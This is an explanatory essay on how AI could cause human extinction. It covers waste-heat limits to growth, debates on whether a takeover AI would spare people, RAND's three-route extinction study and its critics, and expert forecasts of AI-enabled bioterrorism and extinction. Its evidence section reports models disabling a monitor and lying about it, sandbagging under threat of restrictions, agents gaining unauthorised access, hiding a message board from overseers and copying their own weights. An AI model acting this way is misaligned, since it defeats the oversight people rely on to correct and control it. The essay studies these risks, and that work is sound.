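The underlying calculation is older and was not about AI. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, set out its basis in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). Energy use in the United States had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy used 2.3% because at that rate energy use grows tenfold every century.

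The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight and sheds the same amount by radiating heat into space. Any heat from power plants has to leave too, and the planet can only radiate more by getting warmer. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature (measured from absolute zero, so that today's average of 15°C is 288 kelvin). If human energy use is E terawatts and the greenhouse effect stays as it is, then:

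new temperature = 288 × (1 + E / 121,000)^¼

Starting from 18 terawatts, the figure Murphy used for recent world energy use, this formula gives:

| Years of 2.3% growth | Energy use (terawatts) | Compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.015% | 0.01°C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.15% | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 1.5% | 1°C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 15% | 10°C |
| 400 | 180,000 | 150% | over 70°C |

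The warming would be slight for the first two centuries, pass 3°C after about 245 years, and become deadly by about year 300. Surface water would boil just beyond 400 years, according to UC San Diego's account of Murphy's later work. This warming would add to any from greenhouse gases.

Other researchers have used different growth rates. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) found that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years at a growth rate of roughly 1% a year. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) used 15%, the recent growth rate of AI's demand for power, and calculated that it would take 67 years to reach boiling point. A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), pointed out that people would die long before then.

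Almost all of the difference comes from the growth rate and the assumption that it never falls. In Nachtrieb and Smith's model, the time to boiling is about 10 divided by the growth rate, which gives 1,000 years at 1%, 435 at 2.3% and 67 at 15%. Halving the growth rate doubles the time, whereas halving the world's current energy use would delay boiling by less than five years at 15% growth.

The 67-year estimate also assumes that the world's total energy use will grow by 15% a year from now on. Only AI's demand has been growing that fast, and Nachtrieb and Smith put it at 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If AI's consumption grew by 15% a year from that much smaller base, boiling the oceans would take about 40 years longer.

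Only nuclear fusion, or power sent down from space, could supply this much energy, and no commercial power station runs on fusion yet. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the world would need more than 20 times the energy in all its coal, oil, gas and uranium for the final year alone. Burning fossil fuels would also cause dangerous warming through carbon dioxide long before the heat itself mattered.

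Murphy wrote at the outset that his assumptions were "deeply flawed" and that this was the point, because he wanted to show that growth in energy use has to stop. If people are in charge, they have strong reason to stop it while the planet is still comfortable. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that growth continues beyond that because machines are in charge and the heat doesn't deter them. This is physically possible, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether people will lose control.

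### What would it cost to spare people?

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. A month is one 12-billionth of a billion years, so an AI that planned that far ahead would lose almost nothing. He noted that people routinely spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on things like protecting the environment. Even a faint preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for an AI to accept the delay.

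The waste-heat papers partly support this argument. The Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an economy that keeps growing must soon get most of its energy elsewhere. Soares had already answered a similar point in his post. An indifferent AI can use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system, so it would leave the Earth to people only if it wanted to, even if that meant giving up very little.

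Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated how likely that is in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he described as "pretty low-effort". He agrees with Soares that an AI with total power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, probably through industrial expansion. But he thinks there is about a 70% chance that such an AI would have at least a small reason to spare people and that this reason would be enough. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was at most 10% to 15%. Soares is also pessimistic, because he thinks getting an AI to care slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has measured how much one would care about people, and these numbers are intuitions.

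Greenblatt also lists cases in which an AI's slight preference for keeping people alive would not save them. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that slowed down would lose a large share of the resources to its rivals. Or an AI might never act on a preference so slight. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, which brings his view closer to Critch's.

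An AI that spares people could still ruin the planet. Greenblatt points out that it could boil the oceans and keep some people alive in a shelter.

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Both figures are conditional on a takeover, so someone who accepted them and gave a takeover a 10% chance would put the chance of extinction by this route at 1.5%.

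### Would people notice and stop it?

Pollution usually builds up visibly, which gives people time to object. John Clark Levin argued in a 2026 post that people who learned that the oceans were going to boil would fight desperately to prevent it, and would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. He thinks billions would die purely by accident only if the AI cared enough about people to take power without killing them but not enough to mind killing them afterwards, a combination he considers unlikely.

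This is a good objection to calling the deaths a by-product, but it is much less reassuring about how many people would die. Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over, compared with Greenblatt's 50%, because he thinks most such conflicts would end in deliberate extermination. Even Critch and Tsimerman's story, in which the deaths are supposedly unintentional, includes machines that kill violent protesters "as pests".

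Critch would reply that people may notice the damage too late to act. Even after noticing pollution, governments have sometimes acted quickly and sometimes taken decades. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Governments acted quickly on ozone partly because industry could find substitutes. They have been much slower to give up fossil fuels, on which whole economies depend. In all these cases, though, people still controlled the factories and could eventually change the rules, which they can no longer do in the AI scenarios.

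### Pollution that researchers can measure

Industrial pollution already kills people on a very large scale, though no one intends it to. The Health Effects Institute, an American research organisation, estimated in *State of Global Air 2025* that air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, or about one in eight. Much of this pollution comes from burning fuel in power stations, vehicles, factories and home stoves. Two years of such deaths exceed the 10 million that some writers set as the threshold for a catastrophe, although the deaths are spread across the whole world and the population keeps growing. These deaths show that a by-product can kill millions of people while governments know about it, but they are poor evidence that one could kill everyone.

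AI's share of this harm is small so far. The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will consume about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, and that AI facilities will account for about three-quarters of the increase. Consumption would then grow by almost 16% a year, close to Nachtrieb and Smith's rate. The agency expects shortages of grid connections, chips and power equipment to hold back this growth.

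In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Yuelin Han and colleagues estimated the pollution from the power stations that supply American data centres, from the centres' diesel backup generators and from making the chips. They then used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate the illness and early deaths this pollution causes. They projected that by 2030, American data centres could cause up to about 1,300 early deaths a year and impose health costs of more than $20 billion. Both figures are high-end projections that depend on how fast demand grows and which fuels supply it. Poorer communities bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

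The 1,300 deaths are about one in every 6,000 that air pollution contributes to worldwide. The pollution is a serious local problem, and cleaner electricity and fewer diesel generators would reduce it.

Extrapolating these figures does not lead to the scenarios that Critch or Soares describe. Han and colleagues estimate deaths from particles and gases, whereas the waste-heat argument is about the energy used, which would warm the planet even if power stations emitted no pollution. If AI used a thousand terawatt-hours a year, the heat would warm the Earth by less than one ten-thousandth of a degree.

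Today's small figures do not show that the scenarios are impossible either. Exponential growth looks negligible until quite late, and in Murphy's calculation a century of it adds only a tenth of a degree. But 16% growth over five years, while engineers struggle to connect data centres to the grid, is very weak evidence of 15% growth over 67 years. Data on electricity and asthma are also no guide to whether people will still be able to close a power station in 2060, or whether an AI that could stop them would care if they lived.

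## RAND's test of whether any of three routes could end in extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a project to study whether an AI that tried to kill every human being could succeed. He and his collaborators, an engineer and a mathematician, did not consider how much a powerful AI would care about people, which nobody can yet measure. RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, in May 2025.

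Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the work for general readers. The team counted only the death of everyone as extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. If one person in 10,000 survived a disaster, more than 800,000 people would still be alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the step from catastrophe to extinction a probability of its own. If Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction once a particular disaster has begun, then:

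P(disaster and extinction) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q)

Suppose two people both give AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one puts Q at 99% and the other at 50%, their estimates of extinction by this path are 0.1% and 5%, which differ by a factor of fifty. Neither Sienicki and Sienicki nor RAND gives a value for Q, but the RAND team was investigating it.

The team's starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and spread out to be wiped out. A single counterexample would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one among three routes would not prove it. The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar, because a scenario could be worth worrying about long before anyone had shown it would work.

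### What the team concluded about each route

The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). (Despite the headline, Vermeer describes analysis and arithmetic, not a wargame.) Even a war that used every existing weapon would probably leave survivors. This fits the harvest models, in which more than a billion people still had food two years after the largest war.

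The conclusion on disease was less reassuring. Vermeer calls it a plausible extinction threat, limited mainly by communities that would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The report is more guarded. The researchers could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, "but we cannot rule out the possibility". This means they found no decisive obstacle, which is a weaker result than finding a way for an attack to succeed.

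The team concluded that deliberately releasing vast amounts of manufactured greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could leave nowhere for people to live. Because everyone shares one atmosphere, people could not protect themselves through distance, as they can from a bomb, or isolation, as they can from an infection. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable.

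The report calls this last case "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The falsification is only potential because the researchers found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing the damage. Anyone attempting this would also have to evade international monitoring long enough to complete an enormous industrial project.

The team examined the routes separately, but acknowledged that a determined adversary might use more than one and that survivors of one catastrophe would be less able to withstand the next. The three conclusions may therefore understate the danger somewhat, even if each is correct.

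The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the study among works by people who find extinction plausible, while critics have attacked it as too sceptical. Both readings have some basis, since Vermeer writes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, but also that "it is not absurd to say it could".

### Four things an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes.

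| Requirement | Why the attempt would fail without it |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | None of the three routes would kill everyone by accident, so something would have to keep working towards that end. |
| Control of key physical systems | Software cannot kill people on this scale unless it can act through weapons, factories or other machinery. |
| Human help and concealment | People do much of the physical work an AI would need, and people who discovered the plan could stop it. |
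| Survival without people | Society would collapse before the last survivors died, and the AI would still have to act after losing the people who maintain it. |

An AI would have to meet the last requirement to finish what it had started, even if it didn't care whether it continued to exist.

All four requirements must be met, and the probability of that depends on how closely they are connected. If each had an independent 50% chance of being met, all four would be met about 6% of the time. But an AI capable enough to run factories without people might well be able to deceive people too. If the first requirement had a 50% chance and each of the others had a 90% chance given those before it, the chance of meeting all four would be about 36%. These numbers are only illustrations. Even meeting all four would not guarantee extinction, since the team presented them as a minimum.

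The first requirement seems to conflict with Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis, that catastrophic AI risk does not require an explicit intention to harm, largely because the two works consider different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki include the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence, both of which could leave billions of people alive. RAND's claim covers only extinction by three methods, and does not cover an economy that overheats the planet as a by-product.

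An AI could also adopt the objective of killing everyone without being hostile to people. If it were pursuing some other goal and concluded that people would always be in the way, killing them all could become a step in its plan, which would meet RAND's first requirement.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No published evidence shows an AI system that has adopted human extinction as its own goal, but there is good evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to get the coin.

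A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. This unintended goal led to real harm, but it had nothing to do with killing people. A person could also give an AI system the goal of killing people directly. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted almost everyone dead, and a similar group could give an AI system that instruction if its safeguards failed.

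Whether AI can control physical systems depends largely on what people connect to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says to watch how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and which actions it is allowed to take. Companies may loosen limits on access and permissions because the limits cost money and competitors may not impose them. The July break-in showed that agents can also gain access that nobody granted. Those agents reached computers, but reaching weapons or chemical plants would mean overcoming separate safeguards, many of which involve people and physical barriers.

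Researchers have gathered more evidence about deception. In one laboratory test, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Developers can penalise such behaviour, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models may then learn to hide it better.

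Persuasion also matters, because an AI without robots would need people to work for it. In one experiment, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making more of the answers right. But persuading someone to accept a wrong answer is much easier than persuading thousands of people to join a project that would kill them. An AI would probably have to mislead them about the project's purpose, which is why the RAND team grouped human help with concealment.

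In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that models which behaved deceptively usually failed in basic ways or got caught. That judgement now looks somewhat dated, because METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Still, investigators uncovered the message board within weeks, whereas a project on the scale RAND considered would have to stay hidden for far longer and from many more people.

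Existing AI systems are further from surviving without people than from meeting any of the other requirements. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to new servers. But models tested before 2026 could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Reliable copying would protect an AI from being switched off in one place, but the new server would still depend on power stations, spare parts and repair crews.

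AI's ability to work independently on a computer is improving much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents still failed reliably on longer tasks, though the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2026, agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Keeping an electricity grid and its equipment running for years without people is a different kind of task, and no AI system has done anything close to it.

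The evidence is therefore uneven, which matters because all the conditions would have to be met together. Even if AI rapidly became better at deception, the joint probability would stay low for as long as AI depended on people to keep its hardware running. This is reassuring about the systems of 2026, but much less so about a time when general-purpose robots are common.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's criticism

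A month after the study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such threats, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection was that the RAND team had imagined an AI that tries to kill everyone while people can still resist. The Observatory thinks an AI would more probably take control first, which would require far fewer deaths, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

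The Observatory illustrates this with the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombs killed about 1,150 people, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants, and the country of 9 million surrendered. The example supports the general point that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody, but the ratio understates the force required. Germany had invaded with a large army four days earlier and was threatening to bomb other cities. An AI without comparable physical power could not expect the same result from a similar number of deaths.

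The argument about time is stronger. In a fast attack, an AI would have to meet RAND's four requirements at roughly the same time. After a lasting loss of human control, it would no longer have to hide, it would already control many physical systems, and it could take decades to build machines that work without people. Isolated communities would also be less protected, because an unopposed AI could wait. Only the requirement that the AI have extinction as its objective would be as hard to meet as in a fast attack.

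But this moves much of the difficulty to an earlier step, because an AI would probably need physical power, human help and concealment to take control. The Observatory does not estimate how likely an AI is to take control, or how likely it would then be to kill everyone.

The Observatory also objects that the RAND team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. It writes that trying to predict the choices of something much more intelligent than oneself is "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology". The objection is logically correct, because the hypothesis was about every possible scenario and the team examined only three. Vermeer says they chose these three because people commonly regard them as existential risks, which makes them a sensible but incomplete sample.

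A commenter on the Observatory's post defended the study. They argued that the RAND team had deliberately limited its scope to techniques that might cause extinction, so bringing in loss of control "moves the goalpost". They also thought the critics should have offered a concrete counterexample. The Observatory replied that loss of control makes killing everyone easier, because whoever controls a population can do what they like with it.

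The defence is partly fair, because researchers can reasonably ask a narrow question, and an answer about three methods is useful even if others exist. RAND also addressed loss of control separately in a later report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). However, a study of three methods doesn't support a conclusion about every method. The Observatory quotes the team's main conclusion that it is "very hard for AI to kill us all", which sounds like a claim about every method, although the Scientific American version adds "though not completely out of the realm of possibility".

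The demand for a counterexample is less fair. A critic can show that a list is incomplete without describing another way to kill everyone, and publishing such a description could do harm. The critics have shown that the study can't exclude the routes it left out, but not that those routes are likely.

The Observatory agreed with RAND's decision to focus on what AI could do rather than what it would want, and thought the full report more nuanced than Vermeer's article. The report treats as serious the risks that AI could contribute to nuclear war by deceiving the officials who can order a launch or by gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. But the Observatory interpreted RAND's advice as to wait and see, which it considered irresponsible because a disaster could be the worst in history without causing extinction.

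### Would an AI need robots first?

Some people who write about AI takeover have separately argued for something close to RAND's fourth requirement. AI runs on computers, and people provide the electricity, cooling, replacement parts and new chips those computers need. An AI that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon stop running, so an AI with any long-term goal would have a strong reason to keep people alive until then.

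This argument has an implication for timing that the RAND study doesn't cover. A robot workforce large enough to run an industrial economy would take years to build and would be hard to hide, so governments could watch it grow and decide how much of it to place under AI control. The number of capable robots in factories and power stations may therefore be a better warning sign than a new record score on a reasoning test.

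But nobody would need to build the robots in secret. If they were cheap and useful, companies would buy them openly and governments would welcome the economic growth. People could see the whole process without treating it as a threat until they depended on the machines, as in Andrew Critch's story.

The argument also depends on the AI planning ahead and caring about what happens later. A badly designed system, or one following the orders of a suicidal group, might disregard its own future and so lack this motive for restraint. RAND's practical objection, that survivors would remain when the AI's hardware failed, would still apply.

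Writers disagree about how complete the robot economy would have to be. Chip manufacturing is the hardest part, because it relies on specialised equipment and suppliers in many countries. The RAND team did not need to settle this, because it was enough for its purposes that a machine dependent on human maintenance could not finish killing the people who maintain it.

### Why the study gives no probability

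Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0% and 10%. He and his colleagues did not offer their own estimate, and the only reason he gives is that they doubted such predictions help anyone make policy or reduce risk.

The probability of extinction is also hard to estimate because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, extinction would require events that have either been very improbable historically or never happened at all. He says this introduces "deep uncertainty". Forecasters can't calculate a rate from past cases. For an AI attack, they would also have to estimate the abilities of systems that do not exist and the response of societies that have never faced them. Multiplying such guesses can produce a number that looks more precise than the guesses justify.

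However, the decision leaves readers to interpret "plausible" and "cannot rule out", which could describe a chance of one in a million or one in three. Readers may therefore imagine very different risks, and a government can't determine from the study whether extinction from AI deserves more attention than some other danger.

Most of Vermeer's recommendations do not depend on knowing how likely AI is to cause extinction. He wants fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research into AI safety. All of these would also reduce other dangers, so they could be worthwhile even if the chance were tiny.

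His case against halting AI development, by contrast, needs at least a rough probability. He argues that people should not give up the benefits of AI to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, few people would give up new medicines to remove the risk, but if it were one in ten, many would.

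## Forecasts: what experts said when asked for numbers

RAND's researchers declined to estimate the probability of extinction, but others have asked large groups of people for estimates. They have done this most thoroughly for disease, where forecasters can consider specific evidence from tests of AI models and laboratory trials.

The largest survey on that route is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median answer was 0.3%.

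The institute also asked how 13 possible advances in AI would change the risk. In one, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk in that case at 1.5%, five times higher. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

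The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. They may have linked a high risk to a machine passing the test because they assumed it would be able to do many other things by then. If a machine passes early, without those other abilities, the sensible response may be to treat the test as a weaker sign of danger. There is a little evidence that forecasters responded this way. Later in 2025 the institute put almost the same question to 77 people, and their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the institute had recruited a different mix of people.

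The 100,000 deaths in these forecasts are also only a hundredth of the 10 million that some writers set as the minimum for a catastrophe. In the later survey, "human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. But a small yearly risk adds up. A constant risk of 0.3% a year would mean a 7% chance of at least one such epidemic over 25 years, and 1.5% a year would mean a 31% chance.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safety rules, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

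### What forecasters learned from the laboratory trial

The 77 people in the later survey (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) also predicted the results of Active Site's trial with novices. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecasts were for 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them.

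Experts had underestimated AI on a written test, and the o3 result shows that they can misjudge the speed of AI progress by five years or more. Forecasters then overestimated how much a model's knowledge would help beginners with lab work. The trial therefore gave anyone who had become more worried after the test a reason to become less worried.

Virologists made the largest errors, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters gave 8% and 16%. Much of the virologists' error came from overestimating people who had no AI, perhaps because the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is at first. The two groups were about equally wrong about the effect of AI, which the trial set out to measure. The virologists' medians imply a gain of 10 percentage points and the superforecasters' a gain of 8, but the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group. With groups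 this small, chance could explain the differences between them.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a human-caused epidemic, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change for such a surprising result, but it fits the forecasters' other estimates. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial found much higher success with AI. Their median estimate of epidemic risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. They thus expected ten times as many successful novices to raise the risk only about fourfold, presumably because someone would still have to want to cause an epidemic and complete the steps after the laboratory work.

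The forecasts don't fit together perfectly. Before learning the trial's results, forecasters gave a median estimate of 27% for the share of the AI group that would succeed, and 0.3% for the epidemic risk. When asked to suppose that 25% succeeded in 2026, they gave a median risk of 0.7%, although 25% was slightly below the median they had expected. Medians for separate questions can come from different people, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted themselves. Still, the original 0.3% may have had little to do with forecasters' views about what novices can do.

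The spread of opinion matters more than the change in the median. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, or from one chance in 20,000 to one in 100, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who best predicted the trial had a median of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's.

The forecasters' answers were closer together in the second survey. By then they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group. They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Those forecasts are more useful than the epidemic figures in one respect, because a repeat trial could show that they are wrong.

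### Righetti's six inputs

A researcher can also estimate each step and multiply the results, instead of asking for a total. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. His model leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that do not spread between people.

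He estimated that the yearly probability of such an epidemic is 0.15% without further help from AI. He estimated that it would be 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus in a laboratory and also helped users write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. Righetti rated the evidence for each of the model's six inputs.

| Input | Evidence | Basis |
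|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough education and money | high | statistics, mostly American, scaled up to the world |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | low | expert opinion, which is divided |
| Share who could also succeed outside one, despite the police and other barriers | medium | indirect evidence |
| Share who would try in a given year | low | expert opinion, also divided |
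| Chance that a release would become an epidemic | low | no published estimates |
| Deaths if it did | high | records of natural pandemics |

Three of the six inputs are therefore largely judgements, and the share of people who would try is the hardest to check. Righetti put it at about 0.03 per million for science graduates, or one person in 33 million, which is too low for any survey to measure. An error in any input also causes a roughly proportional error in the result, so if the true rate were ten times higher among everyone in the model, the risk would be roughly ten times higher.

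To estimate the third input and how long people would keep trying, Righetti used case studies of terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters. As a check, he used research on how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, though he acknowledges that these ordinary activities may be a poor guide to terrorism.

In the model, AI increases the number of people who could carry out such an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the additional people have less training, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Assuming that motive is unrelated to education would give a larger increase from the same trial result.

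His 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the additional AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. The overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference, because most of the uncertainty is about things that are the same in both cases, such as how often a release becomes an epidemic. The risk with AI is between seven and nine times higher whether one compares the low ends, the middles or the high ends of the ranges. The model is much better for estimating how a given improvement in AI changes the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

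Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. Their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because they were responding to his analysis. His model also doesn't independently confirm the institute's 0.3%, because he drew on answers from the same 68 people.

The 1.0% figure also depends on an ability that no trial has yet demonstrated. Righetti's threshold is a clear gain on a complete project over three months, but Active Site's novices did separate tasks and showed no clear gain.

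By his calculation, the increase would raise the average number of deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In most years nobody would die this way, and the average comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills perhaps millions. He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's policy.

Later work has relied on judgement for the same reason. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that estimates of cyberattack risk can draw on decades of incident data, whereas the rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that the nuclear power industry also uses structured expert judgement. In the paper's own procedure, experts investigate, discuss, make estimates and then combine them, and language models also play the part of experts. *Open Problems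 in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, records both interest in these simulated experts and concern that nobody has validated them. They are a doubtful source of independent opinion because models learn much of what they know from text that human experts wrote.

### The tournament of 2022

The best-known attempt to cover several routes at once is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Their forecasts are now dated, because the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

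The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for 2100 from Hadshar, Williams, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
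| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from disease | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

For AI, nuclear weapons and disease, "experts" means specialists in that danger. Only seven specialists answered the question about disease. The organisers asked it in a separate survey, without discussion, because they feared that written arguments would spread dangerous ideas.

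Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, and the chance of a catastrophe from disease at 1.8%. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to end in extinction: 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and under 1% for disease. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) suggests that AI stands out because it could deliberately hunt for survivors.

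By the same division, the AI experts expected 25% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, close to the superforecasters' 18%. The two groups' extinction forecasts differed by a factor of eight mainly because they disagreed about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed less about whether advanced AI would arrive than about how dangerous it would be. In a survey after the tournament, members of both groups estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, with and without assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour) would exist by 2070. With that assumption, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, so the experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters'.

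The groups were much closer on natural epidemics, for which there are centuries of records. Williams reports that specialists and superforecasters also gave fairly similar answers about particular ways people might cause an outbreak, such as a laboratory accident or a state's use of biological weapons, but their totals for extinction from disease differed by a factor of 84. Williams suggests that one or both groups had not connected their totals to their answers about particular causes. Alternatively, the specialists may have been thinking of something the questions did not cover, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself.

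### Why nobody was persuaded

The organisers hoped that months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, would bring the groups closer together, but neither group's views changed much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, as people may do when any embarrassment over being wrong is decades away. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

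Other explanations are less flattering to the organisers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, recalled in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the discussion was spread over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements about AI. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and found that many superforecasters regarded recent AI progress as hype.

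The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A more typical group of AI researchers or virologists might have given lower figures.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers partly rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and skill at guessing opinions is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting the future. Hadshar adds that superforecasters were better than the experts at guessing others' answers mainly because they predicted those of other superforecasters,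 a small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds (one in so many) put the probability of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less. That is likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large would far exceed the gap between the tournament's two groups.

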